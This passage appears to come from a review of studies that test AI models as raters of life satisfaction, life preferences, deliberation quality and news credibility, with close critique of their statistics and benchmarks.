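The models' errors were largest in poorer countries with fewer internet users, which probably supply less of the text that models learn from. After adjusting for individual circumstances, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that countries' average satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it, but the models put nearly every country within half a point of that level. People in Mexico, Colombia and Peru are much more satisfied than their circumstances suggest, yet the models adjusted their scores slightly downward or not at all. When guessing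 from profiles, the models also gave too little weight to how much freedom people felt they had over their lives, and this sense of autonomy is also hard to read from people's own words.

To find out why, Pataranutaporn and colleagues invented research findings that linked one absurd trait to higher satisfaction and another to lower, using pairs such as hearing unicorn voices and having a dinosaur companion. They then asked the models to predict satisfaction for traits worded between the two. Three of the four models shifted their predictions smoothly with the wording, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's predictions barely changed. They conclude that the models rely on similar wording instead of understanding the concepts. The experiment only weakly supports this, because nobody knows anything else about unicorn voices, and a sensible person might also guess that an in-between trait has an in-between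 effect. They also found that giving a model research results from underrepresented countries reduced its errors there but didn't eliminate them.

Those models were mostly small, and all are now old. In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion but Largely Preserve Its Socioeconomic Structure*, Powdthavee (September 2026) tested six newer models on 93,901 people in 66 countries to see whether the models' guesses vary as much as people do. The table gives the standard deviation of scores among people at the same income level, averaged over ten levels, and how much the average score rises with each level.

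| | Standard deviation | Reduction compared with people | Rise per income level |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's own answers | 2.17 | | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.86 | 60% | 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.90 | 59% | 0.26 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 0.95 | 56% | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.98 | 55% | 0.25 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.02 | 53% | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.64 | 24% | 0.24 |

All six models reproduced the tendency for average satisfaction to rise with income, but slightly exaggerated it. They greatly understated how much satisfaction varies among people with similar incomes, an error Powdthavee calls compression.

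Good guesses should be somewhat compressed, because the best guess for any one person is the average for people with the same profile, and those averages vary less than individuals do. If the guesses are well calibrated, their standard deviation equals that of the true scores multiplied by the correlation between the two. Well-calibrated guesses that correlate with people's answers at 0.45 would therefore show a 55% reduction. The prompt also asked for the answer each person would "most likely" give, and Powdthavee found that regressions compress the scores too. By the same calibration rule, Gemini's wider spread isn't necessarily an improvement. Unless its guesses correlate with people's answers at about 0.76, some of that spread is error.

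The models did much better at identifying the groups in which satisfaction varies most. In the survey, it varied most among the poorest, whose standard deviation was 45% above the overall average. In Claude's guesses, the poorest group's standard deviation was 58% above the average, though that average was much smaller than the survey's. DeepSeek matched the survey's relative pattern across income groups more closely than regressions trained on the survey answers did. Claude's pattern hardly changed when Powdthavee removed income from the profiles, presumably because education, hardship and social class carry much of the same information. A researcher with a small budget could use such guesses to decide which groups to survey most thoroughly.

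### What compression hides about the worst-off

Compressed scores miss people with very low life satisfaction, whom policymakers most need to find. Suppose life satisfaction in a city of a million adults averages 7 and follows a bell curve. About 53,000 people would rate their lives at 3 or below with the survey's standard deviation of 2.17, but fewer than 200 would with DeepSeek's 0.98. Real answers don't follow a bell curve, so these figures only illustrate how large the error could be. Powdthavee reports that the models broadly identified the income groups where very low scores are concentrated but often got the number of such scores wrong.

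An analyst could stretch the scores until their spread matched the survey's. That might correct the number of very low scores, but it would assign them to the people whose profiles look worst, such as those who are poor, ill or out of work. A desperate person with a good salary and a stable marriage would still score above average, and stretching would raise that score further. In the earlier study, both the models and the regressions made their largest errors for people who rated their lives at 4 or below. Reading what those people write could correct some of these errors, if they write candidly.

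Guesses from profiles are even less suitable for judging whether a policy worked. When Powdthavee raised the income in a profile by one level and changed nothing else, Claude's predicted satisfaction rose by 0.15 points. A government that evaluated a cash grant this way would record an improvement whether or not the recipients felt any better. A program that relieved loneliness would not affect the score unless it also changed something in the profile. Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that such predictions should not replace asking people.

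### Choosing between lives

*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model knows what people want from life, apart from how satisfied they are. The researchers wrote 28 short life stories covering work, family, friendships and death, and randomly varied details such as income and age at death. About 2,900 Americans read pairs of stories and chose the life they would prefer for themselves. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs before the human results were public, so it couldn't have learned them from published research.

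Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a person more often, about 66% of the time, or 68% when it reasoned before choosing. People who saw the same pair again four weeks later repeated their choice 74% of the time.

The model has this advantage partly because its choices are steadier and partly because they usually match the majority's. After allowing for random answers, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that on average 80% of people truly prefer one story in a pair and 20% prefer the other. GPT-5.4 picked the majority's choice in an estimated 86% to 92% of pairs, with a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points. Telling the model the person's age, gender and family situation made no meaningful difference, nor did adding their answers to eight attitude questions.

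GPT-5.4 predicts fairly well what most Americans want but can't identify which of them want something else. If a company used it to judge whether a chatbot's career advice had improved people's lives, the model would tend to apply the majority's priorities to everyone. Someone who prefers a shorter commute or an unusual vocation to a higher income could get a low score for a decision that was good for them.

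The size of GPT-5.4's trade-offs also depended on whether it reasoned before choosing. When it chose immediately, the value it placed on a longer life relative to income was within 50% of the human value. Reasoning first improved its predictions of individual choices but moved its valuations of longevity and of hardship at work further from people's, by between 50% and 150%. Its immediate choices, however, showed an order effect five times as strong as people's and in the opposite direction.

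### What agreement with self-report can establish

A score that correlates highly with self-report contains information about how people describe their own lives, which can be enough for comparing large groups. The score is less useful for individuals, because even at GPT-4's correlation of 0.75, the typical error is about two-thirds of a standard deviation. On a ten-point scale where answers vary as much as in the World Values Survey, that is 1.4 points, several times the effect of losing a job.

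The correlation can also make a score look better than it is. In most of the reading studies, the same person wrote the text and filled in the questionnaire, often in one sitting. A passing bad mood would lower both scores, and someone who hides their troubles may hide them in both places. Self-report is also imperfect, and a rater that reproduces its errors will agree with it more closely. *From prediction to measurement* raises the possibility that text-based scores pick up traits, such as socioeconomic status or gender, that only correlate with the quality being measured. For example, a model might give a writer a higher wellbeing score because their spelling suggests they are educated and live comfortably.

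A low correlation with a questionnaire doesn't always mean that a score is worse. Hobbs and Ong (2023), in *For living well, behaviors and circumstances matter just as much as psychological traits*, studied Americans' answers to the open question "What do you do to make life go well?" Rating scales agreed more closely with other self-ratings than the open answers did, but the open answers tracked health, wealth and social ties about as well as the scales. Some of the agreement between questionnaires apparently comes from their shared format, which doesn't help a rater that reads text.

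*Explaining GPT-4's Schema of Depression Using Machine Behavior Analysis* (2024) found that GPT-4's assessments of depression correlated at 0.71 with people's own reports and at 0.81 with experts' judgments. The higher correlation with experts could mean that the model recognized signs people played down in their own reports, or that it shares the experts' misconceptions.

When a model's wellbeing score and a person's own rating disagree, outcomes that don't depend on anyone's rating could help decide between them. *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring* (2026) applied this check to personality and found that scores a model assigned from people's open-ended accounts predicted both their daily behavior and their mental health. A wellbeing score that predicted later illness or divorce better than the person's own rating would be much stronger evidence than another correlation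 of 0.75.

Nearly all of these studies compare different people at one point in time. Judging whether an app is good for its users requires a score that tracks changes in the same person, and a rater could rank people well while missing those changes. *Estimating Longitudinal Changes in Workday Happiness From Daily Report Texts Among Employees* is an exception. It trained a BERT-based model on daily work reports from one company and tested whether its estimates tracked employees' happiness over time at another. The employees wrote these reports routinely, so the study couldn't show how well the model would work once managers started using its scores.

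## Agreement studies of deliberation quality

Researchers who study debates mostly compare AI raters with trained coders, who read the same transcripts and apply a written codebook. They use coders because no single participant can report how good a debate was in the way that people can report how satisfied they are with their own lives.

### What the Discourse Quality Index counts

Political scientists use "deliberation" to mean discussion in which people justify their positions with reasons that others could accept on reflection, so that argument rather than power decides the outcome. The ideal owes most to the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Goddard and Gillespie (2023), in *Textual indicators of deliberative dialogue*, summarize it as dialogue that is civil, rational, constructive, equal, interactive and for the common good.

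The Discourse Quality Index (DQI), which Marco Steenbergen and colleagues published in 2003, scores speeches against this ideal. A coder reads one speech at a time and considers only the passages that contain a demand, meaning a proposal about what the group should or should not do. The coder rates seven things: whether the speaker could talk freely, how fully they justified the demand, whose interests they appealed to, their respect for groups, their respect for other people's demands, their respect for counterarguments, and whether they sought a compromise.

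Some of these codes take sides in theoretical disputes. An appeal to the common good scores higher than an appeal to one's own constituency, a ranking that theorists such as Jane Mansbridge contest. Others, following Iris Marion Young, want more credit for personal testimony and emotional expression. Liu (2026), in *Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models*, a bachelor's thesis at TU Delft, avoids part of this dispute by keeping only three dimensions:

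| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of justification | Bare assertion | One weak reason | A recognizable argument with a clear premise | Several premises, explicitly linked |
| Respect for groups | Insults or stereotypes a group | Mentions a group neutrally | Affirms a group's standing or contribution | |
| Counterarguments | Ignores opposing positions | Names one but dismisses it | Engages with its reasons | |

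Here is an invented speech from a council meeting:

> The council should close Mill Lane to cars at school times. Drivers hit two children there last year, both at drop-off, and an empty road would have prevented that. Vans could still reach the shops for the rest of the day. The shopkeepers have kept the street alive for forty years.

The speaker makes a demand, gives a reason and links the two, so the speech scores at least a 2 for justification. One careful coder gives it a 2. Another gives it a 3, counting the collisions as a reason for closing the lane and their timing as a second reason, for closing it only at school times. Both give it a 2 for respect because the speaker praises the shopkeepers' contributions.

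The sentence about vans is harder to code because it answers an objection the speaker never mentions, that shops would lose their deliveries. A coder who credits any real engagement with the other side gives a 2 for counterarguments, while one who wants to see the opposing position named gives a 0. Both readings are consistent with the codebook, but if a researcher adds up the codes, the same speech gets 7 out of 7 from one coder and 4 from the other.

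### Models in the coder's place

In an early test, *Towards Qualitative Measurement at Scale* (Bosley, 2024) compared AI models' DQI codes with expert codes recovered from an archived website, using more than 1,000 speeches from the US Congress. Each model received the coding rules, excerpts from up to four preceding speeches, and up to 100 example speeches with the experts' codes. Without examples, GPT-4o's codes differed from the experts' by an average of 0.67 points, and those of two cheaper models by just under 1. With 25 examples, DeepSeek Coder 2's average difference was 0.43 points, and the other models needed about 50 examples to get close to that. Coding a speech with GPT-4o cost about ten cents, while Bosley estimated that an expert would cost $10.

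Bosley concluded that the models code about as well as people, reasoning that an average error of 1 point corresponds to a reliability of about 0.75. This benchmark is far too lenient. The seven scales have between two and five levels, and a program that gave every speech a middle code would have an average error of about 0.94 even if the experts' codes were spread evenly. That program would count as better than a good human coder. The participation scale also lowers the models' average error while hardly testing them. Their error on it was close to zero, presumably because almost nobody interrupts a speaker in Congress. On counterarguments, DeepSeek was still off by about 0.9 with some 20 examples.

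The examples may have reduced error by showing the models how experts apply the rules to real speeches. But Bosley drew them at random, so they also showed how often the experts gave each code, and a model can reduce its average error just by giving the common codes more often. The error on some dimensions rose with more examples, including DeepSeek's error on level of justification, a dimension where understanding the rules should have helped.

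The journal version, Bosley (2025), tested models from OpenAI and Google with 0 to 50 examples in the prompt and compared them with human coders on standard reliability statistics. Bosley again found the models comparable to people. Most of the improvement from adding examples came from the first few, with little more after 25 to 50. The better statistics make this the stronger result. A few dozen hand-coded speeches are therefore enough for the prompt, and researchers can better spend the rest of the coding budget on checking the results.

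### What an equivalence test adds

Researchers can use an equivalence test to assess whether a model agrees with people well enough to replace one of them. They first set the largest acceptable difference between the model and the human coder, and then must show that the entire confidence interval, the range of differences compatible with the data, lies within that limit. Even a high correlation doesn't establish this level of agreement, and an ordinary significance test may find no difference only because the study was small.

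Liu and a second coder each coded 200 speeches on public safety from the UK House of Commons. Four models also coded them, five times each, and Liu took the median. The test compared the models' agreement with Liu to the two humans' agreement with each other, and the difference had to stay within 0.10. This limit also applied when the models' agreement was higher, because models that agree with a person much more than another person does may just be giving the most common code.

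The main statistic was Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance agreement, as kappa does, but stays high when one code dominates. The table gives AC1, with weighted kappa in parentheses.

| | Justification | Respect for groups | Counterarguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and second coder | 0.78 (0.12) | 0.94 (0.25) | 0.48 (0.05) |
| Liu and models | 0.74 (0.10) | 0.89 (0.23) | 0.48 (0.10) |
| Second coder and models | 0.87 (0.57) | 0.93 (0.40) | 0.76 (0.17) |

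All three confidence intervals fell within the limit. The widest, for counterarguments, ran from −0.06 to 0.06. With 30 speeches instead of 200, it would have run from about −0.16 to 0.16. A significance test would still have shown no significant difference, but the equivalence test would have failed, as it should with so little data. Liu concludes that the models can code justification and respect on their own, but people should review or exclude the models' codes for counterarguments.

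Equivalence to a pair of human coders means less when the humans agree poorly with each other, and by kappa these two barely agreed beyond chance on justification or counterarguments. Liu switched to AC1 as the main statistic because kappa can fall sharply when most speeches get the same code. But AC1 can be misleadingly high in the same situation. Liu gave 89% of the speeches a 1 for respect, so a program that gave every speech a 1 would have an AC1 of about 0.94 with Liu. That is as high as the second coder's AC1 and higher than the models', and the program would pass the equivalence test.

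The AC1 figures also appear to contain an error. On counterarguments, the models gave the same code as Liu to 45% of speeches and a code two steps away to 33.5%, which leaves 21.5% one step away. With half credit for near misses, observed agreement is 0.56. The standard formula for weighted AC1 puts chance agreement at 0.47, so the coefficient should be

(0.56 − 0.47) / (1 − 0.47) ≈ 0.17

and not 0.48. Liu's figures match a formula that divides chance agreement by the number of codes on the scale, in this case three. When the standard formula is applied to the two humans, using their reported kappa, their agreement on counterarguments falls to about 0.29. The models then fall short of the human baseline by about 0.11, just outside the limit.

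The verdict also depends on which human serves as the reference. Liu, who wrote the codebook, gave 47.5% of speeches the top code for counterarguments, while the second coder gave it to 1%. They disagreed over the same question as the coders of the Mill Lane speech. Liu credited any substantive engagement, but the second coder required an explicit rebuttal. The models' codes were closer to the stricter reading. Based on the published figures, if Liu had measured the models against the second coder, their agreement would have exceeded the human baseline by 0.28 and failed the test in the other direction. The prompt may have contributed by instructing the models to choose the lower code when two seemed possible.

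Liu blames the codebook's wording for the split, and this seems right. A better model can't recover a distinction that the rules leave undefined. Agreement among several models doesn't help either, although *From DQI to C-DQI* treats it as a sign that a codebook is reliable, on the grounds that different models are more diverse than human annotators with similar backgrounds. Liu's four models agreed with one another on counterarguments more than the two humans did, but, as with the Thai bar-exam answers, that doesn't make their reading right.

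### One model against eight annotators

Gelauff and colleagues tested how many human annotators GPT-4 could match. They randomly drew 30 contributions, half by men and half by women, from 6,232 in online discussions of climate change and voting systems. Eight research assistants and GPT-4 rated each contribution for justification (here, the use of examples or anecdotes), novelty, building on earlier statements, and likely benefit to the discussion that followed. The researchers then compared GPT-4 with every possible individual, pair and group of three among the assistants, checking whether the model's rating or the group's average was closer to the average of the remaining assistants.

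GPT-4 beat individual annotators on all four criteria. Pairs beat it on justification but lost on the other three, and groups of three beat it on all four. Averaging makes a group's ratings more reliable, as it does for repeated runs of a model. Groups also have a small advantage because their average can be 3.3, while the model has to choose a whole number. The exact ranking is uncertain because there were only 30 statements and agreement among the annotators was weak to moderate. The results still suggest that GPT-4 was a reasonable substitute for the one or two assistants that most projects can afford. Rating a 45-minute discussion cost less than $4.

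GPT-4 was stricter than the annotators on justification, by 0.64 points on the five-point scale, and more generous by about 0.3 points on the benefit to later discussion. A team that compared GPT-4's scores for one event with human scores for another would mistake these scoring differences for a difference in quality between the events. In a blind comparison, the annotators still preferred the model's ratings and one-sentence explanations to those of their colleagues, though this may partly be because the model's explanations were well written.

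Gelauff and colleagues then used the scores to test a feature of their platform. When a participant has not asked to speak for three minutes, a pop-up message encourages them to contribute. The software randomly withholds about 15% of these nudges so that their effect can be measured. Participants asked to speak within 30 seconds after 10.5% of the 27,899 nudges shown, compared with 6.4% of the 5,222 cases where the nudge was withheld. The platform's designers also needed to know whether nudges produced worse contributions, but reading thousands of transcripts by hand was impractical. The model scored statements made after a nudge slightly higher on all four criteria, by 0.03 to 0.07 points.

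This is a good use of an AI rater, because its strictness about justification affects both groups of statements equally, and no participant knew about the scores or had a reason to raise them. But only 301 statements followed a withheld nudge, so the margin of error on justification is roughly ±0.16. About two in five of the statements that followed a nudge would not have been made without it, and these could have been about 0.3 points worse than the rest without the study detecting it.

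Experimenters have since used such scores as their main result. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), an AI rater applied an adapted DQI to every relevant chat message, and each group's score was the average for its messages. The researchers compared the rater with Gemini 3.1 Pro and checked 108 random messages by hand. A check of that size can confirm that the rater is accurate overall, but is less able to show that it makes the same errors in both arms of an experiment. If reflecting with an AI led people to write longer or more polished messages, a rater that overvalues polish would give them higher scores even if deliberation had not improved.

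### When the definition of rationality moves

Ordinary online comments are a harder test than parliamentary speeches. *Can we use automated approaches to measure the quality of online political discussion?* (Stolwijk, Boukes and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 50 automated measures of interactivity, political diversity, rationality and incivility, ranging from word lists to GPT-4o, on 3,862 hand-coded comments posted under news videos on YouTube and Twitter. Newer methods generally did better, but the size of the improvement varied widely. For incivility, Llama 3.1 scored only 0.08 higher than the best word list.

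The study's supplement, *Automatedly Measuring Deliberative Quality*, shows how unstable the results for rationality were. Precision is the share of a model's "rational" labels that match the human coders' labels. Recall is the share of comments the coders labeled rational that the model also labels rational, and F1 combines the two measures. The second column can be calculated from precision and recall.

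| | Share labeled rational | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human coders | 18% | | | |
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 4% | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, short prompt | 10% | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, codebook prompts | 52% | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.47 |

Llama has almost the same F1 with either prompt, but it labels about a tenth of the comments rational with one and more than half with the other. A newspaper that wanted to know whether its readers argue rationally could get either answer from the same model. Comparisons over time are safer if the prompt and model stay fixed, but only as long as the errors don't change with the subject or style of the comments.

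The human codes were also a weak standard. The coders' agreement on rationality had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.23, compared with 0.67 on incivility, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both people and models recognize insults more easily than reasoning. Low F1 scores for rationality therefore partly reflect noise in the human codes, and a model could apply a sensible definition consistently and still score badly. Stolwijk and colleagues recommend checking every measure against hand-coded comments, and choosing the prompt on one set of comments and testing it on another. When the coders disagree this much, such a check can reveal a very bad prompt but can't identify the best one.

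### Length as a stand-in for argument

A rater can agree with human coders without following the arguments being rated. *Public Discourse in Online Environments* (Oswald, 2023), a dissertation on online debate, compared hand-coded Reddit discussions about the 2020 wildfires in Australia and California with simple automated measures. Comment length, combined with a low score from a program that detects toxic language, predicted how much argumentation the human coders had found. Neither measure assesses whether the reasons support the conclusion.

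Some of this relationship with length is legitimate, because two reasons take more words than one. Length becomes a problem when something else makes it vary. Oswald warns that such measures probably also reflect how sophisticated a speaker's language is, and so the speaker's social background. A rater that relies on length would then give educated people credit for reasons they didn't offer, and too little to people who make a good point briefly.

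High agreement with human coders can't rule this out. Suppose that human codes for justification correlate at 0.6 with length, and an AI rater's scores at 0.8. Even if the two had nothing else in common, they would correlate with each other at 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If the observed correlation is 0.60, the part that remains among comments of equal length is

(0.60 − 0.48) / √((1 − 0.6²)(1 − 0.8²)) = 0.25

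A high correlation would then have come mostly from length. Correcting for length is somewhat too severe, since it also removes the length that comes from giving more reasons. To separate length from reasons better, a researcher could add a sentence containing no new reason to the Mill Lane speech, such as "This matters enormously to every family in our town, as all of us here surely understand," and see whether the score for justification rises.

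Liu told the models to ignore length and fluency and capped speeches at 200 words. Speakers in Gelauff and colleagues' study had only 45 seconds each, which also limits how much length can vary. Both designs reduce the effect length can have on a model's judgment, but telling a model to ignore length doesn't guarantee that it will.

In the supplement to Stolwijk and colleagues' study, however, formulas for two surface features, reading difficulty and formal language, were poor at identifying the comments that coders called rational. The formality measure flagged 17% of the rational comments and 32% of the others. Human coders evidently don't mistake formal language for argument, so a rater that did would agree with them less. Length is a more worrying cue because human codes correlate with it too.

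AI-written discussion may be especially hard to grade with the index. In *Evaluating AI Dialogue with the Discourse Quality Index*, Okuhara and Ito (2025) ran 60 discussions among copies of Claude 3.5, giving the facilitator a different personality in each of ten conditions. Overall scores stayed between 8.20 and 8.50. Okuhara and Ito take this as evidence that discussion quality holds up whatever the facilitator's personality. It could equally mean that models almost always produce courteous text that gives reasons, leaving few differences for the index to measure. They also found that less agreeable facilitators produced better discussions (p = 0.03), but if they tested all five personality traits, there was about a 15% chance of at least one result that strong by luck.

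### What a transcript leaves out

The *Online Deliberative Matrix*, a framework for evaluating internet forums, separates what an observer can see in a discussion from the participants' attitudes and from the results. The visible features include justification and replies to others, and the attitudes include reflexivity, empathy and sincerity. A politician can give reasons they don't believe and thank opponents they don't intend to listen to, and the speech would still score highly with both the DQI and an AI rater. *AQuA* (Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) describes a Listening Quality Index whose highest stage is that the speaker feels acknowledged, which a researcher can establish only by asking the speaker.

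Changes of mind are also mostly invisible, because participants rarely announce them and may reconsider days later. Surveys before and after a discussion can detect them, and Gelauff and colleagues propose combining such surveys with their scores. A survey alone can't show whether a change was for the better, since people can also yield to pressure or a bad argument, but it provides evidence that doesn't depend on how the speeches sound. Such evidence is scarce. Goddard and Gillespie reviewed 67 studies and 123 indicators, and according to Liu, they found that many DQI-type measures relate only weakly to outside criteria.

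A transcript also leaves out people who never spoke. The DQI's participation code records whether someone interrupted a speaker, but not who stayed silent. Most people on the open internet stay silent, and they differ from those who write. Oswald found that nearly everyone in a German sample came across some political content online, but people with more extreme views made more use of the platforms where users discuss politics. Scores for comments on those platforms describe only the people who chose to comment.

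Averaging makes this omission more serious. If five participants' contributions score 4, 4, 4, 2 and 1, the group averages 3. If the last two participants stop talking, the average rises to 4. On Gelauff and colleagues' platform, people who spoke less also tended to get lower scores, so the nudges brought in participants who tended to lower the average, and a designer who cared only about the average would have reason to turn the nudges off.

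## Agreement studies of truthfulness and source credibility

An AI rater could be asked whether the claim "Electric and hybrid vehicles make up 30% of all cars on American roads" is true, whether the website that published it is reliable, or whether the surrounding article is fair and well supported. Vehicle registrations show that the claim is false. No record can settle whether the website is reliable, because that depends on hundreds of articles and on practices such as correcting mistakes and naming its owners, and someone has to decide how much each counts. An article can also be unfair without containing a false sentence, for example by giving accurate figures for new car sales and letting readers assume they apply to every car on the road.

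A claim can be looked up only if a record exists and people agree on what the words mean. Most claims about private conversations have no record to check, and people disagree about what "the economy is doing better" means. Researchers therefore compare AI ratings mainly with the verdicts of professional fact-checkers and rating services.

### Rating news outlets

The best-known test is *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), in which Loru, Nudo and colleagues gave six models the homepage text of 2,286 English-language news sites and asked whether each was reliable. NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate news sites on accuracy, corrections and transparency, had rated 1,188 of them reliable and 1,098 unreliable. The models flagged 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites. They did worse on the reliable ones. GPT-4o mini wrongly flagged 32% of these, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick wrongly flagged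 35%.

Such errors would matter more on a platform where most outlets are reliable. Suppose 900 of 1,000 outlets are reliable, and a rater flags 95% of the unreliable ones but also 32% of the reliable ones. It would flag 95 unreliable outlets and 288 reliable ones, so about three-quarters of its warnings would be wrong.

Another rating service, Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), sorts outlets into low, medium and high credibility. The models often agreed with it on more than 90% of the low and high outlets, but they differed from one another on the medium ones. GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick called about three-quarters of the medium outlets unreliable, while Gemini 1.5 Flash divided them almost evenly, 52% to 48% in *Decoding AI Judgment* (2025), the study's first version. The prompt allowed only two labels, so a medium outlet had no correct answer. The split therefore mainly shows that the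 models set different thresholds for reliability, although Loru and colleagues take it as a sign that models struggle with borderline cases.

More worryingly, among outlets that NewsGuard considered reliable, the models flagged right-leaning ones as unreliable more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues suggest that extremist rhetoric and misinformation often occur together in training data, so models may confuse ordinary conservative journalism with conspiracy sites that use similar words. When the models listed the homepage words behind their "unreliable" verdicts, they repeatedly included "trump", "biden" and "deep state".

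### The same verdict by another route

Loru and colleagues argue that a model can match experts' verdicts without following the experts' procedure. When they gave the models only an outlet's web address, Gemini's F1 score fell from 0.86 to 0.78 and GPT-4o mini's from 0.79 to 0.77. Much of the agreement therefore came from what the models already associated with the outlet's name. The researchers warn of "epistemia", an illusion of knowledge that arises when plausible answers replace verification. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends the argument by describing language models as systems that complete patterns and don't form beliefs.

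A model's rating can match the reference rating for a bad reason. In an example from *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026), a Llama model gave the website gooddaytemple.com a low rating because it couldn't find any information about the site being reputable. MBFC also rates the site low, so this would count as a success in an agreement study, even though the same reasoning would lead to a low rating for any honest news site that started last month.

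Using reputation can be reasonable. People do it too, and a homepage often doesn't reveal who owns an outlet or how it handles corrections. Reputation is least useful for outlets that are new, obscure or under new management. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 between a model's built-in trust in news brands and MBFC's ratings, but the study covers only eight brands, and the correlation's confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 1.00.

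Loru and colleagues compared how 50 volunteers and a set of Gemini 2.0 Flash agents evaluated news outlets using the same steps. Each participant chose and ranked five of six criteria, read the outlet's homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict on its reliability. Both groups ranked factual accuracy first, but the agents then favored transparency about ownership, while the volunteers gave more weight to tone and writing quality. On the 27 Italian outlets that both groups rated, the volunteers' verdicts were essentially unrelated to NewsGuard's. The agents flagged every unreliable outlet, but also many reliable ones.

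Loru and colleagues suggest that the volunteers probably reasoned about accuracy while the model relied on word associations. But the experiment recorded choices and ratings, so it can't establish how either group reasoned. If anything, the agents' stated criteria were closer than the volunteers' to those of professional fact-checkers.

*Beyond Verdicts* (Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou, 2026) examined the reasoning more directly, using 84 false health claims that misrepresent real scientific papers, each with an expert's explanation of the error. Given the full paper and detailed instructions, GPT-5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B called the claim incorrect in about 74% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 45%. The researchers then split the explanations into separate arguments. Only 19% of GPT-5's 158 arguments matched an expert's, but 82% either matched or passed checks that they were grounded in the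 paper, relevant and sufficient.

So a model can reason validly without following the experts' procedure, which weakens the inference from "different" to "illusory". Two features of the study may make the models look better or worse than they are. The three models also judged whether the arguments were relevant and sufficient, and they may share blind spots. Because every claim was false, a program that always answered "incorrect" would have scored perfectly.

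Another approach is to have the model answer the experts' questions. In *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*, Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues (2025) put 18 questions about each outlet to GPT-3.5, covering its factual reporting and its stance on public figures and topics such as climate change. A simple text classifier then predicted MBFC's three-level factuality rating from the answers. Its predictions matched MBFC's rating for 80.6% of outlets, compared with 51% when GPT-3.5 rated outlets directly by name and 57% when every outlet was rated "high". The researchers also used MBFC's definitions of left and right in 16 policy areas, but only to predict political bias.

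The comparison favors their method because the classifier learned from MBFC's ratings of other outlets and the directly prompted models did not. Some of the improvement may come from learning how MBFC tends to rate outlets. GPT-3.5 also answered the fact-checkers' questions from memory, without doing the checking that a fact-checker would do.

### Checking claims against evidence

A model given the right verdict may still be unable to support it. Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of LLMs for Countering Misinformation*, told three small models whether each of 12 political statements was true, then asked them to prove or disprove it with headlines from ten named news outlets. A news database contained nothing similar to 3,990 of the 4,096 headlines that GPT-4o mini cited, or to 1,795 of Claude 3.5 Haiku's 1,805. Gemini 1.5 Flash usually left out the headline or the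 source. GPT-4o mini and Claude also favored left-leaning outlets. The models had to recall headlines from memory because they couldn't search the web, and some of the unmatched headlines may be real articles missing from the database.

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on about 6,100 claims that PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale from "true" to "pants on fire." Standard models had F1 scores of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 without search, and reasoning models did little better. Web search brought only moderate gains, although PolitiFact's own articles were online. When the researchers supplied summaries of those articles, GPT-4o's F1 score reached 0.90.

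That figure overstates how well the model checks facts, because each summary included PolitiFact's verdict. GPT-4o had to identify the relevant article and copy its verdict, which is useful when a politician repeats an old falsehood but not when a claim is new. The six-point scale also makes the low scores look worse, because a model that is one step off counts as wrong, even though the choice between "half true" and "mostly true" is a matter of judgment.

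Newer systems check long answers claim by claim. *GauntletScore* (2026) breaks each claim into parts and asks more than one AI reader about every part, and it matches the best published checkers on a public benchmark. The benchmark tests whether a given document supports a claim, which is easier to judge than whether the claim is true. Even so, newer models still sometimes add unsupported claims. On one summarization test, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had an error rate of 12.1%, compared with 7.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

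Evidence is also scarce for obscure subjects. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) reports an audit of 20,092 claims in AI-written encyclopedia articles. As the subjects became more obscure, the share of claims confirmed as true fell from 94% to 56%, while the share found false stayed below 2%. At least 42% of the claims about the most obscure subjects could not be verified, so the audit does not establish *LLMPEDIA*'s conclusion that the model asserts no more falsehoods about obscure subjects. About 3% of all claims about the most obscure subjects would be false if the unverified claims were as accurate as the checked ones, and about 12% if a quarter of the unverified claims were wrong. Wider searches could verify more claims but might also turn up web pages altered to mislead AI search.

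### AI-written notes on X

Community Notes lets users of the social network X write and rate short corrections to posts. X shows a note publicly when people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to submit AI-written notes. Li and Bakker submitted such notes for three months, using a system that searched the web and X. Their paper, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), compares the system's 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts.

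On a scale from 0 to 100, politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about 10 points higher than the human ones. The advantage was similar among left-leaning raters but only about 1 point among right-leaning raters. Raters more often praised the AI notes' sources and neutral language. But among ratings that were at least partly critical, raters called the AI notes incorrect about as often as the human ones (24% compared with 23%). The higher scores therefore probably reflect better sourcing and tone rather than fewer factual errors. Raters also said more often that an AI note wasn't needed (37% compared with 26%), frequently because the system had corrected a joke.

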